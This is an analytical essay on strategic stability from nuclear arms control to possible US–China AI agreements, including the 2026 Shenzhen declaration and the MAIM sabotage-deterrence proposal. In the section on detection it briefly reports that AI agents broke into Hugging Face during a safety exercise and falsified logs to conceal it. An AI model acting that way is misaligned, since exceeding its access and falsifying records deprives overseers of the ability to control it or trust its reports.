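The leaders had described the subject differently before they signed. A week earlier, the State Department said the leaders would discuss peace and "denuclearization", Vesti reported. In his opening remarks, Trump talked about reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk that somebody would use them. Xi called for maintaining "global strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). The Russian–Chinese statements use the same phrase. The joint text omits "global", but it is not known whether the Americans asked for this. Putin told reporters afterwards that the three had discussed security "in the broadest sense of the word", the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty reported.

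The next day, Ryabkov applied Russia's broad definition of strategic stability to the declaration's fourth point, its most specific nuclear commitment. The point concerns only nuclear risks, but in reply to a question from the Russian news agency Interfax, he said that these could not be considered apart from "all factors" affecting strategic stability. He thought it rash to reduce stability to nuclear weapons when new military technologies were constantly appearing, and called this a "narrowed approach". He also said that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, with Washington alone or with China as well.

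He still called the declaration's wording a common denominator for the three powers and a possible starting point. Putin was more modest, acknowledging that the leaders had not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

China's position is less clear. It has long insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any arms control, and Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that it still does. But the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi, who hosted the summit, left this condition out of his statement there. Trump had told Fox News that morning that the Chinese would ask him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping their own buildup. Kang puts the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 warheads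 each and the Chinese one at more than 600, so even that cut would leave the United States with about five times as many as China. Xi's one omission is weak evidence of a new policy, and Ryabkov said he understood that the Chinese position had not changed.

### What the promised dialogue could do

A dialogue on nuclear risks could be useful even without a common definition. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could warn one another before they launch certain missiles and space rockets. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, so only one between the United States and China is missing. China voluntarily notified the United States of two missile tests over the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a permanently staffed center for urgent messages, like those in Washington and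 Moscow. Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism at the summit.

These measures resemble the clause on accidents in the 1990 statement. A government can announce a launch whether it thinks stability depends on warheads, interceptors or the enlargement of NATO. The same analysis suggests a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, the New START figure, which China is unlikely to reach even with every launcher loaded. This limit would be much harder to maintain without verification. It would also revive the old dispute, because Moscow would presumably question its value if American defenses kept growing. The European Council on Foreign Relations expects that talks may well stall over disagreement about the sources of nuclear risk.

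Nobody has yet scheduled the talks. Foreign Minister Wang Yi promised working-level coordination after the summit. A week later, according to the regional news agency Bashinform, Putin's foreign policy aide Yuri Ushakov said no three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned, although the foreign ministries could arrange them. On December 3 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, praised the meeting as "Shenzhen 1.0", the start of a new kind of coordination among major powers, in remarks carried by TASS's *Chinese diplomat hails trilateral summit as major step toward new model*. He hoped the meeting would produce results but gave no date for a dialogue.

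## Why did the agreement on strategic stability not last?

The common understanding of June 1990 broke down in two stages. In 2001 and 2002 the United States stopped looking for an agreed relationship between offense and defense. From about 2010 Russia tied strategic stability to political questions, such as interference in other countries' affairs, that the 1990 statement had not mentioned. The five main explanations have different implications for when the break came and which government caused it.

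| Explanation | When the break should come | Who should break away |
|---|---|---|
| Power shifted | Soon after the Soviet collapse of December 1991 | The United States, whose position had improved |
| New weapons outgrew the terms | When the weapons appear | The country that faces them |
| The 1990 text left defenses unsettled | Whenever somebody plans a large defense | Either, but always over defenses |
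| Domestic politics rewarded departure | After an election or a scare at home | The government with most to gain at home |
| Interests only happened to coincide | When the terms stop suiting one side's forces | That side |

### A shift in power

The first view is that the 1990 terms suited two roughly equal powers, and that the United States had no reason to keep them once it became much stronger.

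Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, uses bargaining theory to explain why states fight even though war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One reason is the commitment problem. Nobody can enforce a settlement between governments, so it may fail if one of them will later have a reason to break it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that several versions of this problem share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

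A simplified version of a bargaining model of war can also describe an arms agreement. Suppose a deal gives one side a share *x* of whatever is in dispute. If that side broke the deal, it could expect a share *p*, its bargaining power, minus the cost *c* of breaking it. The deal lasts while *p* − *x* ≤ *c*. With *x* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.1, the deal fails once *p* exceeds 0.6. If the other side faces the same cost, it will want to leave once *p* falls below 0.4.

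The model correctly predicts which country would abandon the agreement, since the United States left the ABM Treaty and Russia defended it, but it predicts the timing badly. In June 2000, eight and a half years after the Soviet collapse, Clinton and Putin still called the treaty a cornerstone of strategic stability and said that further reductions would rest on a foundation "tested over decades", according to the Public Papers of the Presidents. They reaffirmed the treaty again later that year. Bush, who succeeded Clinton, gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, although the balance of power had hardly changed since the June 2000 statement.

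A defender of the model can reply that the penalty for leaving, *c*, fell. If *p* had risen only to 0.55, the deal would hold with *c* at 0.1 and fail with *c* at 0.04. Russia could not punish an American withdrawal in 2001, and Putin's mild response suggests that he knew this. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured *p* or *c*, and one can make the model fit any date by choosing their values.

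The simplification also ignores renegotiation, among other things. If *p* rose to 0.75, any new deal with *x* between 0.65 and 0.85 would satisfy both sides. START II resembles such a deal, since it gave Washington the ban on land-based MIRVs that Moscow had refused in 1990. A shift in power therefore explains new terms better than it explains the absence of any terms.

It also ignores the future, which matters more. In the full models of preventive war, the declining side starts the war before it gets any weaker. Fearon argues that this side fears a later attack less than the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In one of Powell's examples, patient states fight when the shift in the chance of winning exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the disputed value that a war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of the value, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage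 points. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. This may be why a declining Soviet Union made concessions instead of attacking, although leaving a treaty is far less destructive than a nuclear war.

The model's single *p* also cannot represent a country that lost much of its economic and conventional strength but could still destroy the United States. In the model, each state is a single actor without parties or parliaments, and both know *p* and *c*. In reality, neither government knew how well missile defenses would work, and Russia had some reason to exaggerate its fears. Most importantly, the 1990 statement set no *x* for defenses, so there was hardly a deal on them to break.

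Another commitment problem that Powell discusses fits the Russian side better. States sometimes bargain over sources of power, so a concession today leaves the side that made it weaker tomorrow. START II required such a concession from Russia, which was to give up its land-based MIRVs while the United States remained free to leave the ABM Treaty. The Duma tried to address this problem with the conditions it set in 2000.

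The balance of power also shifted back toward Russia. *Strengthening Strategic Stability with Russia*, a RAND paper by Chivvis, Radin and colleagues, notes that Russian military capabilities declined for most of the two decades after the fall of the Berlin Wall and later grew considerably. Russia asked for more as it grew stronger, as might be expected, but its 2010 doctrine already took a broad view of strategic stability when the main rearmament program had barely begun.

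### New weapons

The 1990 understanding may have gone out of date as conventional missiles became far more accurate, cyberattacks became possible, and more countries acquired nuclear weapons. If this were the main cause, the disagreement should have started when the new weapons appeared.

The disagreement started with missile defense, an old issue. Dvorkin places the newer Russian worries, about conventional precision strike, hypersonic weapons, cyberwarfare and space, in the years after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which both governments had called a cornerstone. The 1990 joint statement had allowed for new technologies, so their appearance alone was no reason to abandon the agreement.

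According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S. and Russian Nuclear Concepts, Past and Present*, the main external challenges in Russia's 2014 military doctrine begin with NATO's growing military power and its expansion toward Russia. American weapons come later in the list.

The Russian scholar Mikhail Troitskiy (2021) goes further and calls the argument from new weapons disingenuous, because both governments deliberately developed the weapons and then asked to revise the definition of strategic stability to accommodate them, as though the weapons had appeared on their own. He also points out that a commitment to reduce incentives for a first strike doesn't depend on which weapons exist, so governments can still pursue it in a world with hypersonic missiles.

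The best answer to Troitskiy is that governments have to turn their aims into treaties, and new weapons make treaties harder to write. Two governments could agree entirely about first strikes and still disagree about which weapons to count. New START covered only strategic arms, yet it allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required, by Dvorkin's count, 42 kinds of notification. A treaty that included shorter-range launchers would need much more inspection and notification, because many of them can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

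The growth in the number of nuclear powers is a similar difficulty. In 2012 Putin complained that Russia and the United States could not go on "endlessly disarming themselves" while others built up their arsenals. Moscow's inconsistency on this point weakens the explanation. By 2020 it opposed the American wish to bring China into the talks, and in 2026 it was asking for Britain and France to be included.

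### Defenses left unsettled

The two governments returned to the same argument about defenses in 1991, 1999, 2001, 2010 and 2025, despite changes in their leaders and arsenals. This suggests that the problem lay in the 1990 text itself.

Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, calls the relationship between offense and defense the backbone and main problem of the whole dialogue. The governments had avoided settling it at the Washington summit of December 1987, where they agreed to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" while carrying out the research and testing it permitted. Moscow thought this confined SDI to the laboratory, but Washington disagreed, and Nazarkin says the formula solved nothing. When he took over the Soviet delegation in 1989, one of its two negotiating groups dealt with defense and space. The Americans sent about 20 people to it and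 the Soviets sent three. He describes the discussion as "absolutely futile", with the record of each meeting repeating the last.

According to the chief Soviet negotiator, those talks were making no progress when Bush and Gorbachev promised in June 1990 to continue them "without delay".

This explains very well what the two countries argued about, but not as well why the argument ended the agreement when it did. The disagreement was present throughout, so it cannot by itself explain the timing. START I, SORT and New START all came into force while it was unresolved. Moscow had reserved the right to leave START I if the ABM Treaty collapsed, but Nazarkin notes that it did not use that right in 2002. Troitskiy thinks the two sides could have negotiated their difference over defenses in the 1990s if both had tried in good faith, and the 1997 agreements on theater defenses give his view some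 support.

Clearer wording in a nonbinding statement probably would not have saved the understanding either. The ABM Treaty was legally binding and clear about national defenses, but George W. Bush still withdrew the United States from it.

Events in 2013 suggest that missile defense was not the main obstacle to agreement. Early that year the Obama administration cancelled the SM-3 IIB, the planned interceptor that worried Moscow most, but talks did not become easier. That summer Moscow showed no interest in an American proposal to lower the warhead limit from 1,550 to about 1,000, and in October Putin reportedly disbanded the group responsible for missile defense talks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Strategic Dialogue* (2013) concludes that political motives had outweighed strategic ones.

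A Russian official could fairly reply that the United States could revive a cancelled program. In 2011 Medvedev had asked for assurances based on "objective military-technical criteria" rather than promises, and had not received them. The SM-3 IIA test of 2020 and Trump's order for the Golden Dome later strengthened the Russian argument. The commitment problem applied here too, because Washington could make a concession but could not bind its next president to it, and Congress would not have approved a treaty that did.

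### Domestic politics

Troitskiy agrees that missile defense began the erosion in the 1990s, but he thinks that fears about political regimes caused most of the later erosion, especially in the 2010s. In his account, the Kremlin believed that the United States and some of its allies were trying to change Russia's government. Nuclear weapons, and a readiness to threaten their use, were a powerful deterrent against this. A definition of strategic stability that required only nuclear restraint would have removed that deterrent, which he describes as trying to "declaw the Russian bear". Moscow therefore wanted stability to include guarantees that outsiders would not interfere in its political system. In a version for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, he calls this a major step toward hollowing out the concept.

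If he is right, the political additions should have followed scares at home, and the timing fits fairly well. By the Carnegie Endowment's account, Russia's ruling circles concluded after the mass protests of 2011 and 2012 that cooperation would let the West erode their system of "managed democracy". They distrusted joint missile defense and further nuclear disarmament, among other forms of cooperation. The declaration with China that added non-interference to the definition of strategic stability came in 2016.

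The strongest objection is that Moscow took a broad view long before it feared for this regime. An article in Russia in Global Affairs traces the demand to consider all factors to the Soviet principle of "equal security" of the late 1960s, under which negotiators were supposed to consider everything that affected the balance of power. Gorbachev's concept of 1991 was broader still. Troitskiy also attributes the fears to "Russian policymakers" without naming any. Moscow's more recent conditions for resuming the dialogue concern its position abroad. Krivolapov (2025) reports in *U.S. Homeland Missile Defense, Great Power Competition, and Arms Control* that Washington must first stop seeking Russia's strategic defeat and the two must resolve their differences over European security.

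This objection narrows Troitskiy's argument but doesn't refute it. "Equal security" was about forces and bases, so it can explain the conventional missiles and space weapons on the Russian list, but not the elections and uprisings, which are the items he set out to explain.

He also explains American policy by the nature of regimes, in this case foreign ones. He thinks Washington became more willing to threaten nuclear use because it doubted that some authoritarian governments with weapons of mass destruction would behave rationally. The more obvious domestic cause is American support for missile defense. The Senate would not accept the 1997 agreements, and the Carnegie Endowment describes missile defense as a "sacred cow" in Congress. The Obama administration gave technical reasons for cutting its European plans, although the cuts were plainly meant to address Russian concerns. In 2012 a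 live microphone picked up Obama telling Medvedev that he would be more flexible on missile defense after the election. Chivvis and colleagues expected that even reducing the deployments in Europe would take a great deal of political capital.

The change of president explains why the agreement ended when it did, which the balance of power does not. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, although Clinton had faced the same Congress and the same weakened Russia in 2000 and had tried to keep the treaty in amended form.

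American support for missile defense may have been a popular strategic judgment rather than a product of domestic politics. Americans supported it largely because they worried about countries other than Russia, and the North Korean missile threat was real. Congress also funded missile defense through most of the 1990s without forcing a withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and the Senate approved both START II and New START. Politicians could evidently support arms control and survive politically, as long as it did not restrict missile defenses.

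Opponents of agreement were also active in 1990, but they lost. At a meeting in Moscow on March 30, by Nazarkin's account, the discussion turned to whether the Soviet Union needed a START treaty at all. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary responsible for defense, took the hardest line. He then cited a Washington Post article as proof that even Americans thought the treaty served only American interests, and Gorbachev had to overrule him. That October, the American defense secretary, Dick Cheney, spread a claim in Washington that the Soviets had deceived Baker over heavy missiles. Only a formal letter from two Soviet ministers settled the matter. The 1990 understanding depended on particular leaders who were willing to overcome such opposition.

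Domestic troubles in each country could also worsen those in the other. *A Crisis of Diverging Perspectives* (2020) argues that internal vulnerability makes each government overreact to the other, and that the race to overcome missile defenses is one result.

### A coincidence of interests

The most skeptical explanation is that the two governments never agreed on strategic stability. In this view, each favored the theory of stability when it implied that the other side's weapons were destabilizing.

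The two countries disagreed about missile defense long before 1990. In January 1964 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries forgo large missile defenses. The Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow and held that defense was moral and offense immoral. When formal talks began a few years later, each side wanted to limit what the other did better. The Americans were ahead in offensive weapons and wanted to restrict defenses, while the Soviets wanted to restrict offensive weapons because they were making progress on defenses. By the 1980s, according to Nazarkin, the two had completely exchanged positions on missile defense.

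The dispute over air-launched cruise missiles, which Baker and Shevardnadze settled less than two weeks before the joint statement, was just as self-interested, and neither side based its proposed range threshold on a theory of first strikes. Moscow wanted START I to treat any such missile with a range above 600 kilometers as long-range, because its interceptor aircraft could reach about that far. Baker insisted on 800 kilometers, the range of Tacit Rainbow, a missile the United States was testing. He accepted 600 after promising that Tacit Rainbow would never carry a nuclear warhead.

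The two countries also switched positions on treaties. In the mid-2000s Moscow was eager for a new one and Washington was indifferent, but by 2013 the reverse was true. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research organization, argues that Moscow values arms control as a way to equalize the two countries' capabilities and prevent American breakthroughs in missile defense.

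Troitskiy gives the best reason to think the agreement was sincere. He describes the commitments of the early 1990s as costly signals, steps a government would avoid if it were only pretending to cooperate. Washington accepted restraint on missile defense, and Moscow agreed in START II to give up MIRVs and with them some of its ability to retaliate. But these commitments required less sacrifice than they seem to, because the American defenses did not yet work, many of the Soviet missiles were nearing the end of their service lives, and START II never took effect.

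The American policy of putting only one warhead on each land-based missile, adopted in 2010, is better evidence. No treaty required it, and it lasted under presidents who agreed on little else, though it also left more room for warheads at sea.

This explanation is weakest in its use of the word "never." Every lasting agreement serves the interests of those who keep it, so the fact that this one served both governments does not show that it was only a coincidence. A skeptic would also have to show that neither government accepted a restriction it disliked for the sake of stability, but the Soviet Union gave up half of its heavy missiles under START I.

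### Which explanations hold together?

No single explanation covers both departures. The most convincing account of the American one combines three explanations. The two sides had not settled their dispute over defenses, the Soviet collapse allowed Washington to get its way with few consequences, and domestic politics determined when it did so. If the shift in power alone explained the break, it would have come in the early 1990s, and the dispute over defenses had lasted since 1983 without ending the ABM Treaty.

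Russia moved away from the agreed definition for a different mix of reasons. Its habit of counting every factor was inherited from the Soviet Union, so it needs no special explanation. The loss of the ABM Treaty removed the only text that tied Moscow's idea of strategic stability to specific limits, and left Russia asking for guarantees that no American president could make binding. Troitskiy's argument explains the political additions, though the case is stronger for the 2016 declaration than for the 2010 doctrine, whose wording is ambiguous.

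New weapons are the weakest explanation for the original break. They made the Russian list longer and any future treaty harder to verify, but the two governments were already disagreeing about interceptors before most of these weapons mattered. The view that the agreement rested on a coincidence of interests is partly right. Washington and Moscow did share an idea about vulnerable missiles with many warheads, but each applied it most readily to the other's forces.

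It is unclear whether a better bargain in the 1990s could have lasted. It would have needed to allow a small American national missile defense and cap it at a number Russia could accept. Clinton wanted such a defense and Putin had been open to some changes in the treaty, so the idea was not unrealistic. But a third of the Senate could have blocked the cap, and if it had passed, it would still have had to outlast a president who did not think Russian missiles were the problem.

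## Could AI powers agree on a concept of stability that lasts?

Like a cap on interceptors, an agreement on AI would have to outlast changes of president, and also changes in the technology, which now come more often than elections. An AI stability concept would be an agreed account of which AI capabilities or actions would give a rival state reason to attack, sabotage or race. No governments have agreed on one. The United States and China have made some narrower commitments without Russia. The Shenzhen declaration, which all three issued in November 2026, does not mention AI.

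### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Biden and Xi made an early commitment in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In terms of Schelling's numerical example, such a promise may lower the chance that one side attacks by mistake, but it doesn't change the value of a successful surprise attack. It also required little of either government, since neither is known to have planned to hand that decision to a machine, and an outsider could hardly check whether they kept the promise.

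During Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They did not fully agree on a name for the dialogue. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported.

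The incident channel needs a rule about what counts as an incident, and the specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a warning when an autonomous AI agent gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would wait for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's rule might lead the two governments to exchange many warnings about harmless events, while under Chan's a warning might arrive after the victim had begun to suspect an attack. As of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

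Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for Washington on the US-China AI dialogue, said in November that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that later topics could include agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Both governments would like to avoid these dangers, but neither topic concerns which government will have the stronger AI.

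It is not clear whether the November round took place separately from the Shenzhen summit. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed at the summit that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls more generally for AI to remain under human control and does not mention military decisions.

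TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have yet to explain which military actions are "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an officer who approves every target a machine recommends, at a rate of one every few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to act faster than an adversary, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear limits exist.

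Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would be, or when or how the two would set them up, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Still, the announcement was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race.

### Beijing's "constructive strategic stability"

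China treats the AI talks as part of a much broader relationship with the United States. In September its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called them integral to "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that, by China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, the two sides will also write an action plan for building this relationship.

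Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that Taiwan "bears directly on strategic stability in China-US relations". He uses the term in Warner's third sense, or something close to it. If AI talks are part of a relationship that also depends on Taiwan, a dispute over Taiwan can end them, as one ended the two countries' nuclear talks.

Washington seems content not to engage with the phrase. Stefanovich, writing in Россия в глобальной политике before the September visit, found it curious that the administration had no apparent interest in discussing the substance of the idea. This may be prudent, since an American government that accepted the phrase could later be told that it had also accepted the Chinese position on Taiwan. But the arguments about the 1990 statement also began with one side letting the other use an undefined term.

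The two governments also disagree about the role of other countries. Guo wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in October for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

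### Deterrence by sabotage

The most developed proposal for AI stability starts from the question that the official talks avoid, which is what a government will do if its rival is about to pull far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their answer Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their argument has four steps:

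1. A state tries to get far ahead, most likely by letting AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that each work 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If all this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year.
2. Its rivals are in danger whether or not it succeeds. If the state loses control of the system, everyone may suffer. If it keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to override even the nuclear deterrents of other states.
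3. The rivals therefore disable the project before it is finished.
4. The state foresees this and does not try.

The rivals could spy on the developer, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. If that did not work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, and after that they could bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also claim that this kind of deterrence already exists, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Building a large data center underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

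*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments would have to work to keep the arrangement stable. It recommends that they explain to each other how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities, and agree not to fortify them, with the ABM Treaty as the model for that agreement. It also recommends inspections, so that nobody bombs a data center that only runs a consumer chatbot.

That comparison leaves out half of what made the nuclear relationship stable. The ABM Treaty left cities exposed, but each side also wanted its weapons to survive. MAIM exposes the rival's most valuable strategic project, which is concentrated in a few large buildings and so is more like a silo with ten warheads than a city. Under the narrow definition, nuclear deterrence works when neither side has reason to strike first, whereas MAIM works only if each side would strike first, at least by cyberattack,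 whenever the other tried to pull far ahead.

This does not refute the proposal, because a government that loses a data center can still retaliate with its submarines. But it means that "stability" under MAIM would not reassure a supporter of the 1990 statement, since the governments would have to stay permanently ready to attack each other's industry.

### Detection, red lines and striking early

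For the threat to work, each side must know what the other is building. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this easy, since one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They may be right about today's companies, but their strategy also asks developers to protect their models from theft by terrorists, and better security also keeps out foreign spies. They could answer that intelligence agencies will always get past defenses that stop a terrorist group. Security would then have to stay within a rather narrow range, strong enough to stop criminals but too weak to stop China.

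Even a spy who gained access to an AI company's records might not learn what its systems had done, because the records could be false. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, VOA reports, citing Reuters.

The point at which a rival should act is even harder to define. Fully autonomous AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from today's AI-assisted research, might serve as a red line, but companies are likely to cross it gradually as people check less of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues write that, in general, a state can expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". In 2010 Lavrov claimed the same freedom to judge American defenses, but acting on that judgment would only have ended a treaty, whereas under MAIM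 it could lead to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues list the definition of escalation thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

An uncertain red line also gives a worried government reason to act early. Suppose it thinks the rival project has a 10 percent chance each month of passing the point after which sabotage no longer works. If it waits six months for better evidence, the chance that it will be too late is 47 percent. If inspections persuade it that the monthly chance is only 2 percent, that figure falls to 11 percent. To reduce the danger of hasty attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues mainly propose more transparency and more ways of disabling a project without explosives. Inspections would reveal a country's most valuable commercial secrets to a rival, so they suggest that AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, an idea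 they call speculative.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence promising compared with a race, partly because it would slow both sides down, but also warns of military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. An agreement not to fortify data centers is meant to prevent that. It would probably meet the same opposition in the US Senate as limits on missile defense, since it would require Americans to leave their most valuable computers open to Chinese attack. It would also be hard to word, because companies also fortify their data centers to protect them against criminals.

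The paper also doubts that sabotage could stop AI progress for good, but it has little disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues on this point. They do not want the standoff to last for decades, and see it as a way to gain time for verification.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether governments would carry out the threat. As examples of how a rising rival tempts others to act, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple the Chinese nuclear program. In both cases, however, the United States held back and the rival got its weapons. Stuxnet shows that a government will use covert sabotage when it can, but its target, Iran, had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate as China or the United States could.

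### A threshold that doubles every four months

Negotiators might try to avoid these judgments by writing a number into the agreement. One candidate is the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic both reported in 2026 that task horizons were doubling about every four months. At that pace, they would grow eightfold in a year. If the best systems could do a 40-hour task when the agreement was signed, a year later they could do a 320-hour task, or eight working weeks.

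The table shows how many times longer the tasks become over three periods. New START entered into force 22 months after the presidents agreed to negotiate it, and the ABM Treaty provided for a joint review every five years.

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 22 months | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | 161 times | About 1,000,000 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 45 times | About 33,000 times |
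| 7 months | 3.3 times | 9 times | 380 times |

The last column is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will hold for five years. But even at a much slower pace, a treaty drafted as quickly as New START would be out of date before it took effect.

The consequences depend on how the number is used. If it is a ceiling, both sides give up more each month by respecting it and become more tempted to leave the agreement. If it triggers a warning, it soon covers ordinary products, and the people who staff the channel will stop paying attention to the warnings. A government could set the number far above current systems, but then it would restrict nothing until systems reached it.

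Task horizons measure what a system can do, not how powerful a state is. Suppose China is four months behind, and the best American system handles tasks twice as long as the best Chinese one. After a year, both have improved eightfold and the ratio is still two. Both would have passed the threshold without any shift in the balance between them. The balance can also shift when the systems themselves do not change. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese firms can rent computing power. This may have reduced the number of copies of a model that Chinese firms could run, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on the number of chips as well as the quality of the systems.

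The case that worries them most combines the two measures. If the leader alone worked at ten times the normal speed during its four-month lead, it would make 40 months of progress. Its systems' task horizons would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold, while its rival's doubled once. The tenfold figure is their illustration, and it's unclear whether faster research would lengthen task horizons in proportion. But if something like this happened, it would be the large and rapid shift in power that makes bargains fail in Powell's models, and any promise made beforehand would be hard to believe.

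A fixed number therefore goes out of date quickly, but a fixed condition doesn't have to, as Troitskiy argued about first strikes. For AI, the condition might be that neither side's systems threaten the other's ability to retaliate. This would cover some of the dangers in *Superintelligence Strategy*, such as AI that could locate submarines at sea or mobile missile launchers, and missile defenses good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. The governments could discuss those dangers under the narrow definition of strategic stability, without a new concept. An AI-enabled cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure but left its nuclear forces alone would have to be discussed separately.

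### Designs and precedents

| Design | Nearest nuclear precedent | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed phrase without a definition | The Shenzhen declaration | Each government supplies its own meaning |
| A ceiling on capability | New START's limit of 1,550 warheads | The number goes out of date within months |
| A ban on particular acts | The ban on interfering with the satellites that verify a treaty | Disputes over who did what |
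| Warnings about incidents | Advance notice of missile launches | Late or incomplete warnings |
| Mutual exposure to sabotage | The ABM Treaty | Fortification and false alarms |

The third design has the best record. The ABM Treaty (1972), START I (1991) and New START (2010) all barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means the other used to check compliance. The rule lasted because it described an act and did not depend on how good the satellites were. A promise not to use AI against another country's nuclear command or early warning system could work the same way, and it would still be meaningful after thirty doublings. The rule that a human must take part in major military decisions also describes an act, and it could last if the governments wrote it down and defined "major".

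Such rules cover only a small part of the problem and leave open how large a lead each country will tolerate from the other, which is the closest thing in AI to the old dispute over missile defense. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne, while Hendrycks and colleagues say superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel described by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, neither country has much reason to accept a settlement yet, because each expects its position to improve.

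Leaving that dispute open is riskier now than it was in 2010. Both sides could accept New START's wording on "current" defenses partly because missiles and interceptors take years to build, so the disputed balance was still recognizable when the argument resumed. An agreement that depended on "current" AI would be out of date within a year.

Regular revision is the obvious remedy, but the nuclear treaties did it badly. Reviews every five years did not keep the ABM Treaty in force, and New START's joint commission had no way to settle a disagreement about new weapons. An AI agreement would need meetings at least every few months and a rule for deadlock. The rule could keep the old limit in force until the two sides agree on a new one, which would favor whichever side prefers the old limit. If the limit instead lapsed without agreement, either side could end it by refusing to agree. Negotiators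 would have to choose between these rules with these effects in mind, and a technical body could handle the other revisions without Senate approval for each change.

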